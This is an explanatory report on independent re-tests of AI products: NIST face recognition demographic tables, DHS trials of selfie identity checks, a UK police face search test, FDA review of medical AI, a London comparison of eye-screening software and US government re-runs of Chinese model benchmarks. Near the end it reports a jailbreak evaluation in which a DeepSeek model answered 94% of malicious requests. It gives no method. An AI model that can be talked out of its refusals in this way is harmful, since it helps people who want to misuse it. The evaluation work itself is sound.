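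NIST last updated its demographic tables in March 2025. They list each algorithm's best and worst false match rates across 50 groups defined by region of birth, age and sex, with the threshold set to allow 3 false matches in 100,000 comparisons overall. Most submitted algorithms still have different false match rates for different groups, according to Grother's 2026 slides. For example, an Innovatrics algorithm from March 2023 falsely matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65 at the same threshold, a more than 200-fold difference.

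### The dispute over "undetectable" differences

The face recognition industry drew a more favourable conclusion from the 2019 study. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* emphasises that the most accurate algorithms had "undetectable" differences between groups. The trade association counted six suppliers of such algorithms, including companies that supplied the FBI and the US border agency. It added that weak algorithms are less likely to reach the market, and that error rates can differ by a large ratio and still be low. In one of its examples, the false match rate for Black women was 0.1%, ten times the rate for white men.

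The word "undetectable" comes from NIST, but Grother and colleagues used it for false positives in some one-to-many algorithms. These algorithms can use a whole database of faces to help offset differences between groups. An algorithm that compares only two photographs cannot do this, and high accuracy does not guarantee that it treats groups equally. Under the question "Is the most accurate algorithm unbiased?", Grother's slides show results for an algorithm from the Chinese company CloudWalk, dated December 2020. With the threshold set for an overall false match rate of about 1 in 33,000, the rate reached about 1 in 150 for the worst-affected pairing of groups.

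Small error rates also grow when software searches a database. If it compares a face with each of *N* others in turn, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − false match rate)ᴺ

The association cites a flight with 250 passengers as a case where a small database keeps false positives down. If someone who is not on the flight walks up to the gate, the chance of a match with some passenger is about 2.5% at a false match rate of 0.01%, and about 22% at the 0.1% in the association's example. An airline could reduce false matches by raising the threshold, but it would then turn away more genuine passengers. Grother notes that some search algorithms don't follow the formula behind these estimates.

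The association also argued that these differences don't matter in police investigations, where the software returns a fixed number of candidates whatever their scores, and a person chooses among them. Grother and colleagues made the same point about the software, but warned that people are often poor at choosing. The association wrote that US police had used face recognition for over a decade without a known mistaken arrest. The Bipartisan Policy Center has since listed three Black men, Nijeer Parks, Robert Williams and Michael Oliver, who were falsely arrested in investigations involving the technology. Detroit's police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" for Williams's arrest. Police forces publish too little data to show how common such cases are.

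The industry is right that a buyer can find search software with very small differences between groups. That does not mean the differences are small in face recognition generally, so a buyer has to look up the particular algorithm.

### From the tested algorithm to the product

A buyer who looks up an algorithm in NIST's results may still not get the one NIST tested. Participation is voluntary, so a vendor can sell face recognition software without submitting it. Vendors that take part submit their software as a sealed file, which protects their secrets, but buyers can't tell from NIST's results whether a product on sale contains the same code.

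Old versions of an algorithm can be much less accurate than new ones. In the Lennon example, two algorithms from 2014 failed to match photographs that newer ones matched easily. NEC made one of the two, and its later software has ranked first in some of NIST's tables. Grother advises customers to write regular upgrades into their contracts.

Developers may also learn something from taking the same hidden test repeatedly, since they can submit a new algorithm every four months and see whether the score improves. But they learn far less from a few summary scores than they would from the photographs themselves. NIST has also replaced some of its test material, suspending its face tests in the summer of 2025 to upgrade its computers and bring in new datasets.

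Grother and colleagues advised owners of face recognition systems to test their algorithm on their own images, perhaps with a testing laboratory's help. Several vendors say they do such tests with their customers, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center, but the results often stay private.

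## Do identity and police systems perform as promised in realistic trials?

Many banks and government agencies let people prove their identity from home. The customer photographs an identity card and takes a selfie. Software then checks that the card is genuine, that the two faces match, and that the selfie shows a live person. NIST's recognition tables cover only the face comparison.

The performance of a remote identity product depends heavily on more than its face matching algorithm. For *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024), Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues had 3,991 people try five commercial products on their own phones. The study had co-authors at the General Services Administration, which buys services for US federal agencies. Three of the five products used face matching algorithms that NIST had tested. The median product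 accepted only 85% of genuine users, according to SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026). By comparison, the median algorithm in NIST's tests misses fewer than 1% of matches between mugshots.

A laboratory run by the contractor SAIC staffs the Department of Homeland Security's test facility in Maryland, where the department has run larger trials of the same kind of product. SAIC also sells testing to other customers, so it gains when buyers distrust vendors' figures. The trials are re-tests because the department and SAIC recruit the volunteers and measure the results themselves. The department withholds the vendors' names, but the trials check one kind of promise, the error rate a product should have at a given setting.

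### Matching selfies to identity cards

When the department planned its first matching test, nobody had a suitable collection of selfies and identity cards from the same people. So the department recruited 1,633 volunteers, who took selfies on an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22. Sixteen vendors submitted software, which staff ran offline. Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* describes the 2024 webinar where the department presented the results.

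Several systems failed before they compared any faces. All 16 could process the selfies, but three could not process even half of the identity cards, and rotated pictures were a common problem. Twelve could compare the selfie with the card photo, but two of those rejected more than 90% of genuine pairs. The median system did well, with a false non-match rate of about 0.2%.

The department had set a target false match rate of 1 in 10,000. It measured each system's actual rate by comparing photographs of different people, and counted a system as off target if its rate was at least three times the target or at most a third of it. It could do this for 14 systems.

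| Impostors | Too lax | Within range | Too strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Same sex and race, similar age | 10 | 2 | 2 |

Yevgeniy Sirotin of SAIC said that, as a rule of thumb, an impostor of the same sex, race and approximate age is about ten times as likely to pass as a random one. A system that meets its target of accepting 1 in 10,000 random strangers would accept about 1 in 1,000 of these closer matches. Fraudsters can choose whose card they use, so a bank should worry about the second rate. Sirotin suggested making the target ten times lower to compensate.

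The systems that were too strict had a milder fault. They were safer than intended but probably rejected some customers they could have accepted while still meeting the target.

### Who chose the thresholds?

The department chose the target, in line with a forthcoming federal standard. Someone then had to work out which threshold on each vendor's own scoring scale would meet it. Biometric Update does not report who did this, so it is unclear whose threshold missed the target.

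My best reading of the evidence would be the vendors, because customers normally depend on them for this information. Aware's *Frequently Asked Questions*, part of a vendor's manual, gives a formula for the expected false match rate at a score threshold *S*:

false match rate = 1 ÷ 10ˢ

Aware recommends starting with a threshold of 4.0, which should give a rate of 1 in 10,000. If the vendors in the trial supplied their thresholds in a similar way, nine of the 14 had miscalibrated their products by a factor of three or more, even against random impostors. If SAIC's staff chose the thresholds using other photographs, the results show only that a threshold chosen on one set of photographs may not work on another. In either case, a buyer cannot rely on a threshold copied from a manual to give the promised rate.

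NIST's tables cannot reveal this fault, because NIST sets every algorithm's threshold to hit the target.

### Spoof detectors in poor light

In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, a study by SAIC and the department, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial spoof detectors, which look for signs of a fake in an ordinary selfie. The vendors had configured them to reject 1% of genuine users. The researchers allowed some leeway by setting the benchmark at 3%.

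In September 2024, 634 volunteers took selfies on the same three phone models, using an app that took the picture automatically, as a real customer would. About half also took pictures with staff help, once in office lighting and once in near darkness. The table counts products by their results on whichever phone gave the most errors. Its last column applies the vendors' own target to the published figures, which are rounded to the nearest percentage point.

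| Conditions | Met the 3% benchmark | Met the vendors' 1% target |
|---|---|---|
| Office lighting, staff helping | 7 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Office-level lighting, automatic app | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Near darkness, staff helping | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Some of the misses in the last column could be due to chance. With roughly 300 people per phone in the staffed conditions, a product with a true error rate of 1% would reject about three and could easily reject five or six. But chance cannot explain the larger failures. One product rejected nobody in office lighting, but in near darkness it rejected 66% of genuine users on the iPhone, 38% on the Pixel and 4% on the Samsung.

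Howard and colleagues estimated that near darkness roughly quadrupled the odds of an error and that the automatic app doubled them. A typical product that rejected 1.4% of users in office lighting would reject 2.8% with the app and 5.4% in near darkness. The choice of phone mattered almost as much as the choice of vendor.

All nine vendors claimed that their products could detect highly sophisticated attacks. The researchers staged no attacks in this study, so they did not test this claim. They warned that a company that rejects too many customers may loosen its settings, which would let more attacks through in good light as well as bad.

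### Combining the three checks

A customer has to pass all three checks, so an error in any one of them can reject a genuine user. If each check accepted 90% of genuine users and the errors were independent, about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) would pass all three. Vemury, who directs the department's biometric centre, warned in 2022 that components may not work together as expected.

In 2025 the department published an analysis of 3,024 combinations of a document checker, a face matcher and a spoof detector. These appear to be all the possible combinations of the 12 document checkers, 12 matchers that could compare faces and 21 spoof detectors in its trials (12 × 12 × 21). SAIC reports that the median combination accepted 46% of genuine users and that fewer than 1% of combinations met the targets for both security and ease of use. Vemury told a reporter that only 5% of combinations verified at least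 90% of genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*.

The median overstates how badly a careful buyer would do, because it includes combinations with matchers that hardly worked. Most of the trouble probably came from the document checkers. More than half of the matchers matched over 99% of people to their cards, and the median spoof detector that uses an ordinary selfie rejected nobody, as Biometric Update reported. The department withheld the document checkers' error rates to avoid helping forgers, but Vemury described them as "quite large".

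### The 2025–26 round

The department ran a new series of tests in 2025, with results appearing into 2026. This time it set two pass marks, a minimum (which it calls a "threshold") and a stricter goal. In the matching test, the minimum allowed a false non-match rate of 5% and a false match rate of 0.05%. The goals were 1% and 0.01%, according to *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud*, an announcement by Paravision, one of the vendors. Ten of 16 systems met every minimum and five met every goal, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*.

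Only one of 16 had met every benchmark in 2024. That was HyperVerge, by its own account in Biometric Update's *HyperVerge only selfie biometrics provider to meet all RIVTD Track 2 benchmarks*. But the scoring changed between the two years. In 2024 a system could fail because its false match rate was too *low*, and two systems missed out only for that reason. The 2025 rules set only an upper limit, and a system could meet the minimum with a rate five times the earlier target. If those two systems had passed in 2024, the number passing would have risen from three to five, a modest improvement.

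Lookalikes remained a weakness, with the median system's false match rate about 11 times higher when impostors resembled the real person in age, sex and race. Only three of the 16 systems kept the rate below 0.01% for these impostors, and of those, only Paravision met all the other goals.

Results were worse for spoof detection. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* covers 12 passive systems, which examine an ordinary selfie, and six active ones, which ask the user for an action such as blinking or turning their head. Eight of the 12 passive systems kept rejections of genuine users within the minimum standard, but only one, Paravision's, stopped enough attacks to meet the minimum for security, missing 1.7% of them. Most of the passive systems could therefore have looked good if vendors had advertised only how rarely they rejected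 genuine users.

Three of the six active systems met at least the minimum security requirement. One of them, from Identy, stopped every attack, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. Identy's system also rejected about 6% of genuine users, just over the 5% limit.

Systems that check identity documents did badly again. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that, of seven systems, one met the Department of Homeland Security's target for catching false documents and a different one met the target for accepting genuine ones.

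### What the vendors announced

Vendors published most of their claims about these trials afterwards, quoting the department's own measurements. Four of the five companies that met all the matching goals identified themselves, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Companies that did badly have little reason to identify themselves, so the public mostly learns the names of the companies that did well.

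Some announcements made results sound better than they were. In *Shufti Recognised As A Top Performer in DHS RIVR 2025*, Fayyaz (2026) wrote on Shufti's blog that the company's 50 false matches in about 250,000 comparisons of similar people were within the department's minimum and goal. That rate, 0.02%, meets the minimum but is twice the goal listed on Paravision's page. Shufti met the goals for random impostors, with 146 false matches in about 7.9 million comparisons.

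Incode announced it had met several of the government's goals, including some for document verification. Biometric Update reported that Incode's document checker accepted 13.79% of false documents and missed the minimum standard for security. Both statements may be true, because the department also scored how often each checker rejected genuine cards.

After the department's 2024 test of spoof detectors, Idemia said that its product had caught every attempt, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*. In the next round, its active system missed 3.3% of attacks. The software had not necessarily become worse, since the attacks or the product version may have changed. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in March that it had met "100% of all performance thresholds" for spoof detection. This was accurate, though its system rejected 4.8% of genuine users,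 close to the 5% limit.

### The software behind Britain's Police National Database

British police use face recognition after an incident to try to identify unknown people in still images. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test, commissioned by the Home Office, of the software that searches the Police National Database, version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID. The report cites no accuracy figure from Cognitec to compare the results with.

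The Metropolitan Police had collected the photographs in 2022 for a test of NEC's software. They show 401 people, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets, in custody-style portraits, selfies, and pictures taken indoors and outdoors with phones and cameras. The laboratory placed one portrait of each person among about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. It searched for each person using their other pictures, then repeated the searches with that person's portrait removed, so any match was false. Because testers knew the right answer to every search, they could count the misses, which was impossible in Evolv's subway trial.

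The software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But a system with no threshold always returns somebody, even when the person isn't in the database. At a threshold of 0.9, the software returned no false matches and found 91.9% of the people who were in the database. At 0.8, it found 99.0%, and 2.7% of searches for absent people produced a false match. At 0.7, it found 99.8%, and 32.6% of searches for absent people produced a false match.

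These false matches fell very unevenly. The next table shows the share of searches for absent people that returned at least one false match.

| Person in the search photograph | Threshold 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| White women | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 0% | 0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
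| Black men | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Black women | 0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |

Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so their 9.9% figure is uncertain by about five percentage points either way. The difference between that and the 0.4% figure for Black men is still far too large to be due to chance.

Raising the threshold to 0.9 removes the false matches but creates a gap between groups in detection rates. At that setting, the software found 98% of the Asian people in the database, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people. The National Physical Laboratory counts a system as equitable if differences between groups are absent, statistically insignificant or inconsequential for the people affected, so the same software can pass or fail depending on its threshold.

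A false match harms somebody in the database, not the person in the search photograph. Most false candidates belong to the same group as the person in the photograph, so the laboratory also estimated which groups the top-ranked false candidates would come from if the search photographs reflected police arrest numbers. At a threshold of 0.7, Asian men would make up 27% of these false candidates but account for about 7% of the arrests in the laboratory's figures. White men would make up 29% of the false candidates and account for about 69% of the arrests. Officers review the candidates before acting on them, but the laboratory did not test how well they do this.

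The laboratory does not state which threshold police use, so the test does not show how often police searches would produce false matches. The false match rate ranged from zero to one search in three across the thresholds the laboratory tested. The test photographs were also generally sharp and well posed, whereas police images vary more in quality. The laboratory notes that forces may need to adjust the threshold to suit their images. A near-perfect ranking score on good photographs is therefore weak evidence of how the system would perform on blurred ones.

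## Does the FDA re-test medical AI, and who does when it does not?

The FDA has more power over AI vendors than NIST or the Department of Homeland Security, because it can keep a medical device off the American market. But it decides by reviewing the companies' own tests. On a general page about product approval, the FDA states that it "does not develop or test products itself". Public health systems have done a small part of the testing that the FDA does not do. In England and the United States, researchers have run competing products on the same patients' photographs to see how well they detect diabetic eye disease.

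### How the FDA clears an AI device

Most AI devices reach the American market through a route called 510(k). The company must show that its product is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already legally on sale. A new kind of device with no predicate can take a slower route called De Novo. Low-risk software, such as a weight-logging app, may need no application, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025).

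A company that makes a program for reading scans typically tests it on scans with known diagnoses and counts the errors. It may also run a reader study, in which doctors interpret the same cases with and without the software's help. The company chooses the cases, arranges for experts to settle the right answers, and reports the results. FDA staff then review the design and the data. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance document on what to submit, has an appendix on validating performance. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency hoped to finalise its guidance on AI devices over the coming year.

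AI devices can be cleared without being tested for whether they improve patients' health, which a hospital might not realise. Clinical Research News' *Global Effort to Overhaul Regulatory Framework for AI Medical Devices* (2026) describes an analysis that found only three of 1,357 authorised devices had been tested for this. The other 1,354 may still have been tested for accuracy, but a program can find tumours accurately without helping patients if it mostly finds tumours that would never have harmed them. The analysis also found posted results for only 12 devices and peer-reviewed publications for only 12, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*.

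Kim (2026), a legal scholar at Ohio State University, argues that substantial equivalence is incompatible with how machine learning works. The objection is persuasive for accuracy claims because two programs with the same purpose may have learned from different patients and may therefore fail on different patients. Similarity to an older product is thus weak evidence that a new one is accurate.

### What the FDA's laboratory does

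The FDA has scientists who could run re-tests. One of the 20 research programmes at its Office of Science and Engineering Laboratories covers AI, but it studies *how* to test devices. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence Program* lists the gaps the programme is meant to fill, including a lack of performance metrics, reference standards and methods for monitoring devices after sale. The office also offers developers a catalogue of more than 100 tools for assessing their own products, according to an FDA bulletin. They include phantoms, which stand in for a patient's body during a scan.

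The agency also pays others to develop test methods. In September 2026 it awarded Cognita Imaging $1.29 million to develop a way of grading AI-written radiology reports with a jury of several language models. The project covers 1 million exams (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*). Such methods could make re-tests cheaper, because two correct reports on the same scan can use different words and a simple answer key cannot score them.

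None of these documents describes the FDA running a cleared AI product on its own data. The agency may have done so without publishing the results, but re-testing is not a routine part of clearance.

The FDA does test some other products, carrying out lot release testing of many biological products, a category that includes vaccines, according to another FDA page. Unlike batches of a vaccine, which can differ, all copies of a program are the same, so one re-test would cover them until the next update. Updates are becoming easier to make, however, because companies can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes to a model and then make those changes without a new application each time. Twelve AI devices authorised in the second quarter of 2026 had such plans, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*.

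### The locked-away images at MIDRC

To re-test devices that read scans, the FDA would need images that developers had never seen. The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC) releases about 80% of its images to the public and withholds the other 20% for testing. The University of Chicago hosts MIDRC, which began in 2020 as a collection for COVID-19 research, and the US National Institutes of Health helps fund it.

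*Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC* (Baughan, Whitney and colleagues, 2023), which has an FDA co-author, describes how the centre keeps the two parts alike. It sorts each batch of patients by hospital, type of scan, COVID-19 status, race, age, sex and ethnicity, then divides each group at random. All of one patient's images go into the same part, because otherwise a program could be trained on a patient's January X-ray and tested on the same patient's March X-ray.

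The centre has planned a route from these images to the FDA. *Centralized Imaging Collaborations for AI Readiness*, a set of 2025 slides by Kinahan, shows a developer asking for a test of a finished algorithm. MIDRC runs the algorithm on suitable sequestered cases and reports the results to the developer and the FDA. Kinahan names no product that has taken this route. *MIDRC mRALE Mastermind Grand Challenge* (Armato, Drukker and colleagues, 2025) describes the sequestered cases as being for "future use" in FDA approvals. Even if developers start to use this route, the FDA would be relying on a test that the developer requested from somebody else, and a developer who expected a bad result could choose not to request one.

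MIDRC has shown that it can run this kind of test. In a 2023 competition, nine algorithms estimated the severity of COVID-19 from 814 chest X-rays that the entrants could not see. The X-rays came from images awaiting release, not from the sequestered 20%. Three radiologists scored each X-ray, and the organisers used the median score as the correct answer. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones and is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. The best algorithm scored 0.885 against the median. The radiologists agreed with one another much less, at 0.68 to 0.74. If the organisers had used one radiologist's scores as the answer key, some of the algorithms' apparent errors would have been the radiologist's errors.

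The collection's origins limit what it can be used to test. Baughan and colleagues used a sample of 5,000 of its patients, of whom 48% had tested positive for COVID-19 and only 27 had an MRI scan. Such a sample would be of little use for checking a program that looks for brain tumours.

### Measuring performance after sale

Since 2025 the FDA has paid more attention to how AI devices perform once hospitals are using them. A device's accuracy can drift as patients, equipment or medical practice change. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA acknowledged that companies test many AI devices mainly on old cases or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict performance as clinical conditions change. It asked how hospitals and companies measure real-world performance, and what should trigger a closer look. The agency stressed that it was not proposing any policy. Comments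 closed on 1 December 2025. In August the FDA (2026) asked for views again, this time on devices that use generative AI, including their monitoring after sale.

The most concrete step is an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in use, announced in December by ECRI (2026), a nonprofit that works on healthcare safety. According to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026), ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from participating hospitals and publish dashboards and evaluation reports. It is recruiting hospitals until March 2027, so it will not have results for a long time.

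Because the FDA is paying for new measurements, the project could produce full re-tests, but only if the hospitals find out what the software missed. A hospital that uses AI to flag possible strokes soon learns which alarms were false, because a doctor looks at each one. To count the missed strokes, somebody must also check the scans that the software passed as normal, or follow those patients to see what happened. A project that only counted alarms would leave the missed cases unmeasured, as New York's subway trial of weapon scanners did.

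Some hospitals may not be ready for this work. ECRI's Marcus Schabacker said hospitals buying AI devices need a way to notice faults and should agree on who may switch a device off (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). The Paragon Health Institute (2025), a think tank, wants the FDA to add inspections of AI devices at the health systems that use them, because some faults take time to appear.

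### Eight eye-screening systems in London

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye, and cause blindness. England's National Health Service (NHS) regularly photographs the eyes of people with diabetes, and up to three trained people grade each set of pictures. Damage serious enough to send a patient to a hospital is called referable disease. Software could reduce the graders' work by clearing the healthiest patients and leaving them the rest.

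*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) describes a re-test of such software by academics and NHS staff, funded by the NHS and two charities. The researchers invited 25 companies whose products had, or might soon have, European approval. Eight submitted software within the 15 months allowed. The researchers ran all eight systems on 1.2 million images from 202,886 screening visits in north-east London in 2021 and 2022. No company had trained its system on these images or could see the human grades.

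The table gives each system's sensitivity for all referable disease and then for its three levels of severity. At the mildest level, the retina has slight damage and signs of disease near the centre of vision. Proliferative disease, in which abnormal new vessels grow, is the most dangerous. The last column gives the share of visits with no visible disease that the system flagged.

| System | All referable disease | Mild, but near centre of vision | Moderate to severe | Proliferative | False positives, no visible disease |
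|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 98.3% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 61.4% |
| EyeNuk | 98.2% | 97.8% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 26.4% |
| EyeCheckup | 95.8% | 94.8% | 99.6% | 97.5% | 50.6% |
| Evolucare | 89.8% | 87.3% | 98.5% | 95.8% | 13.2% |
| Artelus | 87.2% | 83.7% | 98.0% | 98.7% | 38.9% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 83.5% | 98.9% | 97.1% | 8.6% |
| MONA.health | 84.2% | 79.9% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 4.3% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 79.5% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 18.2% |

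All eight systems did well on the dangerous cases. They differed much more on the mildest group, which made up 76% of referable cases. The first column mostly reflects that group, so it is a poor guide to safety. Evolucare's system ranked fourth in that column but had the lowest sensitivity for proliferative disease, missing about 83 of 1,978 cases, while NEC's missed about 10.

NEC's system had high sensitivity, but it flagged 73.5% of all visits, which human graders would still have to review. MONA.health's flagged only 22.8%. Thresholds explain part of this difference, and six of the eight companies offered a second approved setting aimed at more severe disease. But some systems were better than others. EyeNuk's caught more referable disease than EyeCheckup's, with about half the false positives on healthy eyes. Changing EyeCheckup's threshold could not close that gap.

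#### Were they as good as people?

Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that the systems did as well as or better than the first human grader on moderate-to-severe and proliferative disease. The result depends on which human decision the systems are compared with. The first graders marked 95.4% of moderate-to-severe cases and 95.8% of proliferative cases as referable, and every system matched or beat those figures. But the researchers counted a system as positive if it reported any disease or could not assess the image. The first graders noticed *some* disease in 99.4% and 98.4% of the same cases, and only NEC's and EyeNuk's systems beat both figures.

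The second comparison seems fairer to me, because any disease that a first grader notices already gets a further check. It still somewhat overstates how well the humans did. Only 10% of the visits that first graders passed as healthy got a second look, so some of their misses were not counted.

The NHS considers a human grader adequate if sensitivity for referable disease is above 85%, and six of the eight systems met that standard. It also expects specificity above 80%. Only Remidio's system met both standards when specificity was calculated across all visits without referable disease, including those with mild damage. The specificity standard matters less here because it is meant to prevent needless hospital referrals, and these systems would only pass patients on to a human grader.

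#### Unreadable photographs and patient groups

The headline sensitivities leave out visits where human graders judged the photographs ungradable. Those patients also need attention, because a cataract or a small pupil can hide disease. Including them lowers EyeNuk's sensitivity from 98.2% to 97.8% and MONA.health's from 84.2% to 75.2%. The published totals imply that MONA.health's system flagged fewer than four in ten of the ungradable visits. Clinics could catch some of these patients by also sending anyone with poor eyesight to a human grader. When the researchers applied that rule, again leaving out ungradable visits, the lowest sensitivity for referable disease rose to about 87%.

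The London programme serves a very mixed population, so results could be compared between groups. For the two most severe levels, a system's sensitivity typically differed by less than two percentage points between groups, though by up to seven for the oldest patients. False alarm rates varied more, and the direction of the difference could depend on the system. Among people without referable disease, Artelus's system flagged 54% of white patients and 38% of Black patients, while EyeNuk's flagged 36% and 48%. A general claim that such software is biased for or against one group would therefore be wrong for at least one of these two products.

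The study by Rudnicka and colleagues gives buyers a fair comparison of the eight systems. However, it does not compare its results with the accuracy figures the companies had published, so it cannot show how many of those figures were too high.

### The earlier study of American veterans

Lee and colleagues made that comparison in a 2021 American study. They ran seven systems from five companies on photographs of patients of the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a public health system for military veterans. Sensitivity for referable disease ranged from 51.0% to 85.9% and specificity from 60.4% to 83.7%. These results were worse than in the vendors' in-house tests, according to Cleland, Tufail and colleagues (2025), in *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices*.

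At the vendors' request, Lee and colleagues did not name the products. A clinic could learn that one system on sale missed nearly half of referable cases, but not whether it had bought that one. Cleland and colleagues compare this to a trial in which one cancer drug prolongs life and nobody will reveal which. They recommend that researchers admit only companies that agree to publication under their own names. (Several of them also worked on the London study, which followed that rule.)

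The London systems had sensitivities of 84–99%, against 51–86% for the American ones, but part of the difference comes from the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. Four of the eight London systems had a lower specificity than any system in the American study, although EyeNuk's was lower by only a fraction of a point. The other four caught 84–90% of referable cases, which is close to the best American result. The London study also counted any sign of disease as a positive, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity.

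This doesn't account for the system that caught only 51%, since no system in London did nearly as badly. The software may have improved between the two studies. Seventeen of the 25 companies invited to the London study did not take part, and Rudnicka and colleagues raise the possibility that companies with weak products stayed away because the results would be published under their names. The photographs may also have mattered, because the NHS dilates patients' pupils and takes two standard pictures of each eye, which gives software clearer images than it would get in many clinics. Nobody can separate these explanations without knowing which products Lee and colleagues tested.

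### Should the FDA run its own tests?

The strongest reason for FDA testing is that the agency could make it compulsory, if it has the legal authority or Congress grants it. Vendors had too much control over both eye studies. Companies in the American study kept their names out of the results, and most of those invited to the London study declined to take part. A company that needs FDA clearance to sell its product could not decline so easily.

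A common test would also let buyers compare products. If one company reports a sensitivity of 95% on its own cases and a rival reports 92% on different ones, the rival's product could still be better if its cases were harder. The London study avoided this problem by running every system on the same patients.

Industry's main objection is delay. Ordinary 510(k) applications for AI devices took a median of 170.5 days in the second quarter of 2026, according to Innolitics, and the two De Novo applications took 328 and 485 days. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment, though it concerns generative AI and not a proposal for FDA testing. A petition asks the FDA to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) review if the company has already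 obtained a clearance, according to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*. The National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* opposes such exemptions, partly because companies have not adequately shown that their devices work at new hospitals.

Once a suitable image collection exists, testing need not add much delay, because running software on stored images is quick compared with recruiting hospitals and experts for a new study. MIDRC (2023) promotes its sequestered images as a way to make validation for the FDA easier. Complear, a company whose slides appear on the FDA's website, makes a similar case for shared test facilities, which would give small developers access to the same expertise as large ones. It cites the European network TEF-Health as an example.

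Building the collections would be the expensive part. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices for many different tasks, and a set of eye photographs can't test software that reads mammograms. Each collection also needs enough of the rare, dangerous cases. The London researchers needed about 200,000 visits to find 1,978 with proliferative disease, and they could use grades that the NHS had already paid for. The public re-tests so far cover only a small part of the market. Of the 950 cleared algorithms Kinahan counted, 723 were for radiology and only 10 were for eyes.

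Test collections also become less reliable with repeated use. FDA scientists warn that if a company tests successive versions of a model on the same data, the model can end up fitted to that test. Sequestering the data slows this down but doesn't prevent it, as with NIST's hidden photographs, so a public body would have to keep adding new cases.

These costs make it hard to justify a government test of every AI device. A test is much easier to justify where many companies sell products for the same job and a health system plans to use one of them on millions of people, as with eye screening. There the FDA could add a common test to the company's own study. Hospitals would still have to check the product on their own patients, since a good score on London's photographs of dilated pupils is weak evidence of how the product will perform at a clinic that doesn't dilate them.

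## What did the US government find when it re-ran Chinese developers' benchmarks?

Companies could decline to join the eye-screening studies, but anyone can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission by downloading its weights, the numbers it learned in training. NIST's AI centre, CAISI, has re-tested several leading Chinese models since 2025, mostly in this way. It got the same scores as the developers when it repeated their tests, but the models fell much further behind American ones on some tests that the developers had not chosen.

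### The first two evaluations

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of China's most capable AI models. The first, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

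The centre also tested how easily people could misuse the models. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. The American models answered 8%.

In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it close to OpenAI's GPT-5 on exam-style questions. It scored 93.1% on problems from a Stanford mathematics tournament, against 91.8% for GPT-5, and was three percentage points behind on the science questions in GPQA. But it scored 40% on the hacking challenges in Cybench, against 73.5% for GPT-5. CAISI did not compare its results with Moonshot's published scores.

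### DeepSeek V4 Pro

In its May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) checked the developer's claims. Staff first ran the model on rented cloud hardware with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's score on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. This made a faulty setup a less likely explanation for low scores later, since an incorrectly installed model can give poor answers.

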